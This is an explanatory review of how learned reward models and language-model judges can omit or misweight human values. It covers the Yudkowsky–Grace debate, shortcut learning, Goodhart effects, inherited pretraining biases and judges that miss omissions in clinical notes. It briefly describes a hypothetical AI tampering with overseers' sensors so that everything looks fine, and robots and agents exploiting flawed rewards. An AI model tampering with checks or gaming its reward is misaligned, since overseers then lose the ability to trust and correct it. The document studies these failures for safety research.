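How much is lost in Yudkowsky's boredom example depends on how much repeated experiences are worth. If the thousandth replay of a wonderful experience is worth as much as the first, a future of endless replays is very good. It is nearly worthless only if later replays add almost nothing. Most people probably agree that later replays add less, but the example doesn't establish how much less, which is a question about values.

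For a care home, multiplying features seems right at the extremes, since few people would say that comfort makes up for having no say in anything. Multiplying is less plausible in the middle of the range, where a resident might happily give up a choice of lunch for a better mattress. A judge that adds features could therefore work well for ordinary plans and badly for the plans that optimization finds.

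### Small errors and missing noses

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a critique of the argument that advanced AI threatens human existence, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that Yudkowsky's examples show much about trained systems. Each example sets one component of value to zero, and Grace sees no reason to expect the same result from smaller errors. By the same reasoning, human faces would be fragile because a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical face, yet image generators trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might, and Grace compares this to a person writing down human values from memory and forgetting boredom.

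Grace adds that people differ in their values, and that one person might reach different conclusions after different periods of reflection. Human values therefore cover a range, and a system whose values differed slightly from one person's might still fall within it. Grace also asks for an example of values so close to human ones that a system could have them after extensive training, but that would still be disastrous. Valuing satisfaction slightly more relative to joy does not sound disastrous.

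The staff-time calculation supports Grace where returns diminish. If the judge gives comfort a weight of 1.1, safety 0.9 and choice 1, the resulting plan is as good as 99.7 hours divided in the best way. With weights of 1.5, 0.5 and 1, it is still as good as 91 such hours. Moving time between features changes little near the best division, because the gain in one feature nearly offsets the loss in another.

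This support is weaker for two reasons. First, small errors accumulate when many values are multiplied. With a hundred features, half overweighted by a tenth and half underweighted by a tenth, the product falls to about 60% of its best possible value. Second, with a linear score, weights of 1.1, 0.9 and 1 send every available hour to comfort, so an error of a tenth in one weight harms choice as much as leaving choice out of the score.

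In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) accept that some small errors are harmless. If a judge's score is within ε of the true value for every possible plan, the plan it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best plan, because at worst the judge overrates the former by ε and underrates the latter by ε.

They expect a different kind of error, small in familiar cases and enormous elsewhere. Their example is a system that tampers with all the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine. A reward function could be right in almost every normal situation and still reward this tampering. People with different values would all object if they knew about it, so the variety of human values does not make such an error acceptable.

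A zero weight can be an error of this kind, so Grace's small error and Yudkowsky's missing component can be the same fault measured on different plans. Suppose ordinary plans spend between 25 and 40 hours on choice. The term ln *c* then ranges only from 3.22 to 3.69. A judge that replaced it with a constant 3.45 would ignore choice completely, but it would be wrong by at most 0.24 on ordinary plans and by about 8 on the plan with 36 seconds of choice.

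Jenner and Treutlein also dispute the comparison with faces. Image generators can produce new images that resemble the ones they learned from. But people will want some systems to do better than any example, and the obvious method is to search for whatever a judge scores highest. Searching for the image that a face detector rates most face-like does not produce a face.

Grace's side can answer that nobody needs to make faces by searching for the most face-like image, since a generator that imitates photographs works well. The same answer applies to plans if a model writes ordinary ones and a judge picks the best of a few. But training a model against the judge for many rounds is much closer to searching for the most face-like image. Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, found that optimizing an imperfect reward past some critical point often lowered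 the true reward, across a wide range of environments and reward functions. We therefore can't safely assume that a fairly accurate score stays accurate when it is heavily optimized, although a reward can be imperfect without leaving out a component entirely.

How much is lost also depends on how long the omission goes uncorrected. Yudkowsky's argument concerns values that govern the future permanently, with nobody left to restore what is missing. Grace has questioned whether AI systems would take control abruptly, and suggests comparing how fast people can correct a system with how fast its influence grows. If relatives notice within a week that residents no longer decide anything, the home can revise the plan and the judge, and most of the loss is temporary. If the same judge approves plans for thousands of homes and families come to see fixed routines as normal, the loss could last for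 years.

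## How does a judge trained on examples come to ignore something its makers care about?

The care-home judge gave residents' choice no weight because the plans in its training examples never differed in how much choice they offered. More examples of the same kind would not have helped, as the formula used to train reward models shows.

Suppose a reward model scores a plan *a* by multiplying each of its features by a weight and adding the results:

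score(*a*) = **w**·φ(*a*) = *w*₁φ₁(*a*) + *w*₂φ₂(*a*) + …

Here φ(*a*) is the list of the plan's features and **w** is the list of weights. Putting these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

probability that people prefer *a* to *b* = σ(**w**·(φ(*a*) − φ(*b*))).

*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses a model of this form to analyze direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Real reward models are neural networks and don't simply add up a list of features, but the linear version lets us follow what happens to each weight.

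### Features that never vary within a comparison

For each comparison, let **d** be the features of the winning plan minus those of the losing plan. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded preferences more probable, and one comparison moves the weight on feature *k* in proportion to

(1 − σ(**w**·**d**)) × *d*ₖ.

The first factor is the probability the model had given to the losing plan, so surprising results move the weights most. The second is the difference between the plans in feature *k*. If the plans do not differ in that feature, the product is zero and the feature's weight does not move.

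Suppose one plan has marks of 8 for comfort, 7 for safety and 9 for choice, and another has 6, 8 and 9. The difference is (2, −1, 0). With a weight of 1 on both comfort and safety, the model gives the first plan a 73% chance of winning, whether the weight on choice is 0, 5 or −5. If people prefer the first plan, training raises the weight on comfort, lowers the weight on safety and leaves the weight on choice unchanged. Adding more comparisons between plans with equal marks for choice would not change that weight, however many there were.

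The weight's final value depends on the training procedure. Without further adjustment, it keeps its starting value. Many developers use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If each step shrinks a weight by 0.1%, less than 1% of its starting value remains after 5,000 steps. The comparisons keep pushing the weights on comfort and safety back up, but nothing pushes up the weight on choice.

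A feature can vary widely across a dataset and still cancel out of every comparison. If half the comparisons come from strict homes and half from relaxed ones, but each is between two plans for the same home, the home's strictness cancels out. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning how strongly people prefer one answer to another, notes that training supports meaningful comparisons only between items or features that similar comparisons connect.

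Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, make the same point about features of a prompt, which both answers share. If such a feature only adds to the score, it doesn't affect which answer wins. They argue that the effect is seldom that simple. For instance, the best length for a summary differs from the best length for a story, so comparisons can show how the value of being concise changes with the task. Comparisons from strict and relaxed homes might likewise show that comfort matters more where residents decide little. But those comparisons would not show how much choice itself is worth, and the judge needs that to compare a plan that keeps choice with one that takes it away.

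### Features that always move together

Even when a feature varies within comparisons, its weight can't be determined if another feature always varies with it. For example, residents who say they are content usually are. Suppose people care about both the contentment residents express and the contentment they feel, with true weights of 1 and 3, and every training plan rates equally on the two. A plan that is a point higher on one is also a point higher on the other, so its score rises by *w*₁ + *w*₂. The comparisons can establish that this sum is 4 but not how it divides, because weights of (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0) all predict the same preferences.

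If both weights start at zero, each comparison changes them by the same amount, and both end at 2. This solution has the smallest sum of squares, 8 compared with 10 for the true weights, so weight decay also favors it. Optimization can then find a plan in which the two features take different values.

| Plan | Expressed contentment | Real contentment | Judge's score (weights 2 and 2) | True value (weights 1 and 3) |
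|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents are fairly content and say so | 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Residents learn to sound delighted | 12 | 0 | 24 | 12 |

The second plan wins whenever the weight on expressed contentment is above 1.67. Real contentment still counts here, though too little, but an uneven split can bring its weight close to zero. If a network's internal signal for expressed contentment is three times as strong as its signal for real contentment, expressed contentment gets nine times the weight, because a stronger signal both speeds up learning and multiplies what the network has learned. The weights would be 3.6 and 0.4, and the second plan would win by 43 to 20. Expressed contentment is probably easier to detect in a written plan than real contentment.

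Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what people want. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on correcting shortcut learning in reward models, lists length, formatting, signs of confidence and stock phrases among the common shortcuts.

Two features rarely coincide perfectly in real examples, and the exceptions can help a judge learn to tell them apart. In ordinary regression, a correlation of ρ between two features multiplies the number of examples needed for a given precision by 1/(1 − ρ²). That is about 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6, 5 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. But a modest number of exceptions may not be enough. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), reinforcement learning taught language-model agents to run searches on mathematics problems because of a superficial cue in the prompt. The agents clearly learned this habit when the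 cue matched the task in at least 80% of the training examples, and the habit largely disappeared at 70% and below. Whether other cues have a similar threshold is unknown.

More data from the same source may do little to reduce a judge's reliance on irrelevant features. Moya and colleagues trace this reliance to the source itself, where an irrelevant feature may be more common in winning answers or may accompany something people do want. Both patterns persist as the dataset grows. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) reports that, on simulated robot tasks, standard reward models improved slightly and then leveled off as the number of comparisons rose from 200 to 2,000. The paper attributes this to the extra examples reinforcing the models' reliance on the wrong features.

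### Unforeseen inductions

Soares described this danger in 2015 under the heading "unforeseen inductions", starting with a parable rather than a documented experiment. Someone trains a program to recognize photographs of woods with a tank hidden among the trees. It does very well, even on photographs kept out of training, but fails on a new set. The photographer had taken the original pictures of empty woods on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy day, and the program had learned to measure brightness.

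Soares then imagines a training set for human values, in which happy people have high ratings and pointless suffering has low ones. Looking happy and being happy always go together in these examples, and everyone in them has a brain. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, which could lead a system to build machines that imitate happy people, as under Hibbard's proposal. An example of such a machine with a low rating would count against the rule, but developers could easily leave it out because it seems too obvious that the machine is worthless.

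Soares adds that even if the examples cover every relevant dimension the developers can think of, they may miss others. Soares would therefore like systems to detect such gaps and ask about them. These gaps are hard to detect because they produce no errors on the examples the developers have.

The video game CoinRun provides a documented case similar to the tank story. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) explains that the player must collect a coin that is always on the right, and that a trained agent can confuse running right with getting the coin.

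### A controlled test with colors and shapes

CoinRun contains a single coincidence, which makes it hard to tell what determines the feature a learner adopts. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the coincidence systematically. They trained agents to find an object in small, randomly generated mazes. Each agent's target had a fixed color (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring), for twelve possible targets. An agent earned a point for reaching its target and lost a tenth of a point for each step that didn't reach it. If the target was a red cross, training rewarded "go to red things" and "go to crosses" equally.

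Brown and Young trained twelve agents on one target each, then trained copies of them on a second target, for a total of 108 agents. They put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, to see what it had learned to pursue. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colors and shapes that no agent had seen in training, with 100 runs per pair.

The agents chose fairly consistently when the target's color and shape were on different objects. A single score per object for each agent was enough to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs held out from fitting. Shape usually mattered more than color, but this depended on the specific color and shape. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly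 preferred diamonds. Agents trained on black targets relied on shape, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

Earlier training also affected what an agent valued. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross hardly valued crosses, because going to red objects already worked and it had little left to learn about shape.

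Brown and Young explain these results with a simple model. Each stage of training moves an agent's weights from their current values, in a direction set by the target's features, until the target is valuable enough. More noticeable features take a larger share of the change. The fitted strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black, which is consistent with the difference between the red-cross and red-diamond agents. With one set of 57 fitted numbers, the model predicted the preferred object in 88% of clear cases across 298 agents, some of which were trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounted for little of the overall variation.

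The model works much like the contentment calculation. Training determines the features' combined value, while their strengths and starting values determine how that value is divided among them. However, the agents learned from a given reward rather than from preference comparisons, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with a single kind of image-processing network. Such networks are known to favor shape over color. Other features will be noticeable to a language model, so the study supports the general mechanism but doesn't predict which features a language-model judge will adopt.

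### Why held-out accuracy does not reveal the gap

Developers commonly test a reward model on an audit set of comparisons held out of training. If these come from the same source as the training data, they have the same gaps. When choice is equal on both sides of every audit comparison, the judge's weight on it doesn't affect any prediction. When expressed and real contentment always match, a judge that gives them weights of 4 and 0 assigns every audit comparison the same probability as a judge with the true weights. The two judges therefore have the same accuracy and confidence on the audit set, however large it is.

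Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured a milder version of the problem. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of language-model answers rated for truthfulness and for following instructions, and defined the true reward as one quarter of the truthfulness rating plus three quarters of the instruction-following rating. They trained reward models on subsets of the data in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees, then tested each model on new examples with the same correlation and on examples where the correlation was negative.

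| Correlation in training | Accuracy with the same correlation | Accuracy with a negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Guessing would score 50%. A developer who looked only at the middle column would see accuracy fall by less than two points as the training data got worse, while accuracy on the other examples fell by almost seven. The correlation between the two ratings is 0.63 in UltraFeedback as a whole, so the problem isn't confined to artificial data. Even in the most correlated selection, the ratings sometimes differed, so unlimited data could in principle have separated them.

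The gap can be much wider once something optimizes the learned reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

| Task | Learned reward's held-out accuracy | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
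|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the face. In these examples, moving closer to the mouth almost always meant moving further back, and the learned reward favored moving back. The robot carried the spoon toward the head and even behind it. In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing robot than for the successful one, so poor optimization did not cause the failures.

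*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that checking a corrected reward model on an audit set can fail to reveal whether the correction will help. For example, a developer who finds that a reward model favors long answers may correct it and check the result on an audit set. The paper constructs four cases in which everything about the audit set is identical, including the true reward of each answer, and only the language model that the developer then trains is different. In the first case, the correction works. In the second, it works but also shifts the model toward a different irrelevant feature. In the third, that shift comes with no improvement or a loss, and in the fourth, the correction itself does harm. No score computed from the audit set can distinguish these cases. The theorem does not establish how often this happens.

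A single audit comparison of the two contentment plans in the earlier table would expose the judge's mistake, but somebody would have to think to include it.

### Differences that raters overlook

A judge can fail to learn about a feature even when plans do differ in it, because the people comparing them do not notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true difference between two answers by the attention that raters give it:

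log-odds of preferring *a* to *b* = default tendency + attention × true difference.

The default tendency covers influences such as the order of the answers. Suppose there is no default tendency and one plan is better by 3 because it lets residents choose. With full attention, raters prefer that plan 95% of the time. If the loss of choice in the other plan is buried in a timetable and attention is only 0.1, they prefer it 57% of the time. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, this near-even split implies that the plans are almost equally good.

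The labels alone cannot reveal the mistake, because raters with an attention of 0.1 judging a difference of 3 produce the same results as fully attentive raters judging a difference of 0.3. Even if the developer knew how attentive the raters were, finding out which plan was better would take about a hundred times as many labels from raters with a tenth of the attention. An audit set labeled by the same raters would repeat the error.

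Training pushes a feature's weight toward zero if the feature varies across the examples but the verdicts overlook it, which doesn't happen if the feature never varies. Each comparison in which choice differs but the verdict doesn't reflect it trains the judge to treat choice as irrelevant, and more data of this kind reinforces that false conclusion.

Uneven attention can also distort a ranking even when most raters get every comparison right. In Xing's example, A is better than B and most raters prefer it, but they notice B's advantage over a third item, C, far more readily than A's, so the fitted scores put B above A. If each item had a single score, the log-odds of preferring one to another would equal the difference between their scores, so the log-odds for A over B and for B over C would add up to those for A over C. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models,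 depart from this rule by more than chance would explain. Uneven attention would produce such departures, but so could differences in voters' tastes.

### What a pretrained starting point changes

The simplest calculations above start every weight at zero, but developers normally build a reward model from a language model already trained on a large amount of text. A weight that the comparisons don't determine therefore starts with a value inherited from that language model.

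In the linear model, a feature that never varies in the comparisons keeps its inherited weight. When two features always move together, training changes both weights equally, so the initial difference between them remains. If the weights on expressed and real contentment start at 0 and 2, they finish at 1 and 3, which is exactly right. If they start at 2 and 0, they finish at 3 and 1, and the plan that teaches residents to sound delighted wins by 36 to 20. Both judges fit the comparisons perfectly. Weight decay does little to erase inherited weights in a short training run. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.01, it removes about 0.1% of a weight over 10,000 steps.

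Neural networks complicate this because their features share parameters. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) shows that training a two-layer linear network leaves its internal representation unchanged in any direction the training examples do not cover. But training also adjusts the final layer, which turns the representation into an output, to fit the examples, and this changes the output in the uncovered directions too. On ten image datasets, training the whole network gave accuracy 2% higher on familiar data than training only the final layer, and 7% lower on unfamiliar data. The weight a judge inherits for choice could therefore change during training for reasons unrelated to choice.

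Real reward models keep some of the value biases of the language models they are built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten reward models built from two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and Gemma-based models to words about love and relationships. In an earlier study of two reward models with the same developer and the same preference data, one gave its highest score to "Freedom" and the other to "Love".

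Christian and colleagues also trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A model built from a third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Another group's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000, though that group had used a method designed to preserve some of the original model's abilities.

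These tests used mostly one-word answers, so they don't establish how the same models would score a plan for a care home. But "choice" was among the words whose scores rose most as the Gemma-based model trained. If two developers bought the same set of comparisons but started from different language models, their judges could weigh residents' choice differently. Neither developer would find the difference using an audit set where every plan offers the same amount of choice.

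## Does a language model's broad knowledge of human values close the gap?

A feature that never varies in the training comparisons keeps roughly the weight it started with. For a judge built from a language model, that starting weight comes from human writing, and people write a great deal about things that preference data leave out. If you ask a current model what matters in a care home, it will mention residents' freedom to run their own days. It can also explain why few people would want to replay one wonderful experience forever. A prompted judge's standards come from this writing and from its instructions, so it may still account for things that one developer's comparisons leave out.

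### The case for asking the model

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued for optimism based on this kind of knowledge. Barnett was responding to writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky and Soares, who had worked on what Barnett calls the value identification problem. The problem is to produce a function that gives the value of any outcome and that a machine can safely optimize. The MIRI writers had expected this to be hard because of edge instantiation and because human values are complex.

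Barnett distinguishes such a function from a machine that merely understands human values, because that machine might lie or stay silent. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, answered ethical questions openly and usually sensibly. Barnett therefore expected that people could soon ask one of its successors whether an outcome was good or bad and use the answers as the function, which would then be a language-model judge. Barnett required the function to judge as well as an average person and did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

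Barnett rejects the objection that anything we optimize hard has to be better than an average person's judgment. He considers this standard unreasonable, and stricter than the one in MIRI's own essays. In his essay about the burning building, for example, Yudkowsky requires only judgments that his reader would make, such as judging that a mother rescued unhurt is better off than one rescued with terrible burns.

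Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the hard part was getting human values into the machine's preferences, and that their complexity made this harder. He compared a machine's knowledge of human values to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which help but do not address the main problem.

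Barnett accepted one commenter's summary of the optimistic view, in which the pointer to human values is just the code for "now call GPT and ask it what's good". In the next reply, someone objected that it takes equally little code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers, and that nobody thinks this makes AI safe.

Much of this argument concerns whether a machine cares about human values, which matters less for a judge. The developer optimizes plans directly for the judge's verdicts, so those verdicts are the objective whether or not the judge wants anything. The telephone objection is more relevant. A stranger on the phone knows that old people value their freedom. Whether that knowledge affects the stranger's verdict on a care-home plan depends on how much of the plan we read out, what we ask, and how many other versions we have tried on other strangers. Another commenter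 asked whether a model's grasp of human values would hold up under much greater optimization pressure. A sensible answer to an ethical question can't establish that it would.

### Knowing a value and using it

A judge that can explain why residents' choice matters may still fail to mark down a ten-page plan that takes their choices away. It has to notice the loss when it reads the plan, treat it as relevant to the question in its prompt, and lower the score, and it can fail at any of these steps. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn et al., 2026) cites several studies of a similar "value-action gap" between the values that models state and the values their actions reveal.

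In the simplest case,

average deduction = chance of noticing × deduction when the judge notices.

A judge that takes off eight marks whenever it notices the loss, but notices it only one time in ten, takes off 0.8 marks on average. Over many readings, it behaves like a judge that always notices the loss but gives it a tenth of the weight. This resembles Xing's model of inattentive human raters, except that here the language-model judge is inattentive. Training on a wide range of text can teach a judge how much to deduct for the loss without ensuring that it notices the loss.

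Even a small chance that the judge will take something into account helps protect it. In the staff-time example with logarithms, a tenth of the correct weight protected residents' choices far better than a weight of zero. But that calculation kept the weight fixed as the plan changed. The chance that a model takes something into account can change with every rewording of the plan, so we need to know what affects that chance.

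### Finding what matters in a crowded description

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests of moral reasoning give the model the morally relevant facts already picked out. Test writers keep the facts that matter and cut the rest. They also tend to use words such as "steal" and "lie", which signal what is at stake, and to end with an explicit dilemma. A real plan for a care home doesn't single out the facts that matter in these ways. It may have pages on menus, staffing and laundry, and one line on what time everyone gets up.

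Their first experiment used 12 cases of the usual kind, three from each of four published collections. Six language models and 22 members of the public said which features of a case mattered morally, how much each mattered and why, what conclusion followed, and what else they would want to know. For each case, the researchers took every model's first answer and the best of the four to six human answers. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

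The second experiment started with 30 stories from an unpublished collection. GPT-4o removed the morally loaded language and added irrelevant details, and an expert in moral philosophy selected the best 12. The same models, new members of the public and a group of professional philosophers answered, and 586 new people compared the answers.

The researchers scored the answers with the Bradley–Terry model and set the score of the public's answers to zero. The table gives the scores for identifying the morally relevant features. Each percentage is the chance, calculated from the score, that someone would prefer the language model's answer to the human one.

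| Model | Published cases | New cases with buried features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |

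Four models beat the human answers on the published cases, but none did on the new ones, where three fell significantly behind. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse than people at judging how much each feature mattered. But no model fell behind at giving reasons for the features it had listed or at drawing a conclusion from them. This is consistent with the models being better at explaining why something matters than at spotting it.

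The reversal is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. The scores are relative to the human answers, which different people wrote for the second experiment, so part of the change could come from better human answers. The people comparing answers also changed, from mostly North American to mostly British. The philosophers did no better than the public on any question, so the test may not detect fine differences in moral skill. With 12 cases per experiment, one or two odd cases could change the scores a lot.

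*MOREBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark, gives a rough idea of how much models leave out when they reason about a dilemma. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for its 1,000 dilemmas. Some criteria name a consideration that good reasoning should raise. On the 500 public dilemmas, the written reasoning of 14 models from 2025 satisfied about 53% of the criteria for identifying considerations, ranging from 32% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 69% for a Qwen3 model. In a dilemma about using AI for mental health assistance, Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to consider the patients.

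A model that misses half of an expert's list may still reason well, because few people would write down all 23 points either. Experts who were asked for high-quality reasoning of about 500 words earned only a little over half of the maximum score, and longer reasoning satisfies more criteria. But the same models satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding illegal or harmful recommendations, so they were better at avoiding familiar wrongs than at raising everything that deserved attention.

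### Newer models under distraction

Models have improved a great deal since these tests, and one large study of newer models is more encouraging. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on MORPH-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 cases written by GPT-5.4. The cases cover five broad kinds of moral concern, such as care and fairness, in settings from family life to whole societies.

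The researchers compared each model's answers with one another rather than have a model grade them, since such a judge might share the weakness they were testing. Each model listed the morally relevant features of a case, then those of the same case with irrelevant material added. The material could be a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant story, extra details in the case itself, or an unrelated earlier conversation. A model that recognizes what matters should produce much the same list each time.

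To compare two lists, they used a program that turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two texts have a similarity of 1 when their vectors point in the same direction. For each feature on one list, they found the closest match on the other and averaged these similarities. Lists from unrelated cases averaged 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, and these scores served as the floor. Lists from the clean and noisy versions of the same case averaged 0.80 to 0.86, well above the floor for every model and every kind of noise. A much smaller model, with half a billion parameters, scored at or below the average floor of 0.61 in several conditions, so the measure can detect failure.

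The noise did change how many features most of the models listed. Kilov and colleagues think the models were splitting or merging the same points, but acknowledge that some changes in number could reflect changes in content that their measure is too coarse to detect.

They also point out that stability is not enough for moral sensitivity, because a model that gave the same vague list for every case would be perfectly stable. By the same logic, a model can miss a feature in both versions of a case and still pass. If it overlooks residents' loss of choice in both a short, clean description and a cluttered one, the two lists match. The researchers assume that models do well on clean cases, based on earlier comparisons with people.

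The average could also hide the loss of a single feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of the clean case and drops one when noise is added. If the other nine have matches of 0.86 and the closest match for the dropped one is 0.61, the average is 0.835, which still looks excellent. Combining three answers for each version, as the researchers did, also helps to hide misses. If misses were independent, a feature that a model lists only half the time would appear in the combined list 87.5% of the time, while a judge that reads a plan once would miss it half the time.

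Shaw and colleagues measured verdicts instead of lists, and found much less stability. They collected 60 "moral distractors", half of them short stories and half images, all irrelevant to the moral question. An unpleasant one might describe a foul smell and a pleasant one a picnic. They placed the stories before simple choices, such as whether to help a hit-and-run victim, and measured how often four models chose the action that followed a common moral rule. Unpleasant stories lowered this probability by more than 30% on average for Llama-3.2-3B, even in cases with a clearly right answer. GPT-4.1, the largest of the four, also did worse on the clear cases.

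The models were steadier when they judged what other people did, which is closer to what a language-model judge does. Unpleasant stories made Qwen3-4B over 20% more likely to call an everyday action wrong, but did not significantly change GPT-4.1's judgments. On 250 longer accounts of personal conflicts, the effects were smaller and less consistent, and GPT-4.1 again showed none.

MORPH-1K used the same short stories as Shaw and colleagues' study, and the apparent conflict between their results may come from differences in the models and in what was measured. Three of the four models in Shaw and colleagues' study were small, with three or four billion parameters, and the choice experiment allowed only a few characters of output. The models tested on MORPH-1K were far stronger and reasoned at length before answering. One study measured the considerations that models listed, and the other measured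 their verdicts. A model could list the same considerations with and without the picnic but weigh them differently and reach a different verdict. Neither study checked lists and verdicts on the same models.

This is moderately good news for residents' choice. If a plan contains the relevant sentence and someone asks a strong 2026 model to list what matters, clutter probably won't change its answer much. But a scoring prompt rarely asks for a list, and the plan may not contain the sentence.

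### Noticing what is not there

The clearest evidence on missing information comes from medicine. Some doctors use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Three published audits found that between 54% and 86.3% of the errors in such notes were omissions, facts that came up in the consultation but were left out of the note. Developers often check the notes with a language-model judge that reads both the transcript and the note.

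In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model judges catch omissions. Fox, the lead author, is affiliated with Composo, a company that uses one of these judges in production. Composo could benefit if buyers came to distrust ordinary judges, although its own judge was among those that did badly. The researchers have released their test cases, prompts and results.

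They built 500 pairs of notes, each consisting of a complete note and a copy with a single error. In 298 pairs the copy leaves out a fact, and in the other 202 it adds or alters something. Removing a fact was difficult because clinical notes contain repeated information. Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, only 71 passed inspection. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

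The eight judges were versions of one design and all used the same GPT-family model. Some checked only whether the transcript supported the note, and others also checked whether anything important was missing. Some answered yes or no, and others gave a score from 0 to 10. The researchers asked each judge either once or eight times. They measured the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed note below the complete one, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The main results cover the 495 pairs that the researchers kept for evaluation.

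| What the judge checked | Form of answer | Times asked | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Support only | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Support only | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Support only | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Support and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
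| Support and completeness | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Support and completeness | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The first four rows are not very surprising, since a judge that checks only for support does not check for omissions. The last four are more worrying, because instructing those judges to look for missing information raised their results on omissions by only about 0.05 on average.

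In practice, a judge sees one note at a time and has no complete copy for comparison. The two yes-or-no judges that checked for completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the perfect ones. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the perfect ones. It did only a little better when the missing fact was important, scoring the flawed note lower in 68% of pairs when the fact was critical and 57% when it was peripheral. One of the notes it passed left out the patient's allergy to the antibiotic clindamycin.

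Lack of medical knowledge does not explain these results. Fox and colleagues also gave the best judge 300 clinical texts that physicians had labeled, about half of which contained one wrong statement. There was no transcript, so the judge had to recognize the mistake from what it already knew about medicine. It scored the flawed text below the corrected one 83% of the time. The same judge did little better than chance when a fact was missing, even though the transcript containing that fact was in the prompt.

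Their explanation is that the judge can compare a false sentence with the transcript, but the question "is anything missing?" doesn't direct it to any particular fact. The same kind of model did considerably better when it checked a list of facts one at a time, which suggests that it could use its knowledge once it was told which fact to look for.

Letting a judge reason before answering improved its scores but did not close the gap between omissions and added or altered content. In the main tests, the judge answered without reasoning first, as a developer might choose to save money. On a subset of 151 pairs, letting one judge reason at length raised its score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but its score on added and altered content rose too. A judge from Google's Gemini family, which always reasons, showed the same pattern in two of the eight designs, scoring 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered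 content and 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. The choice of model still matters, since this judge flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and rarely flagged perfect ones.

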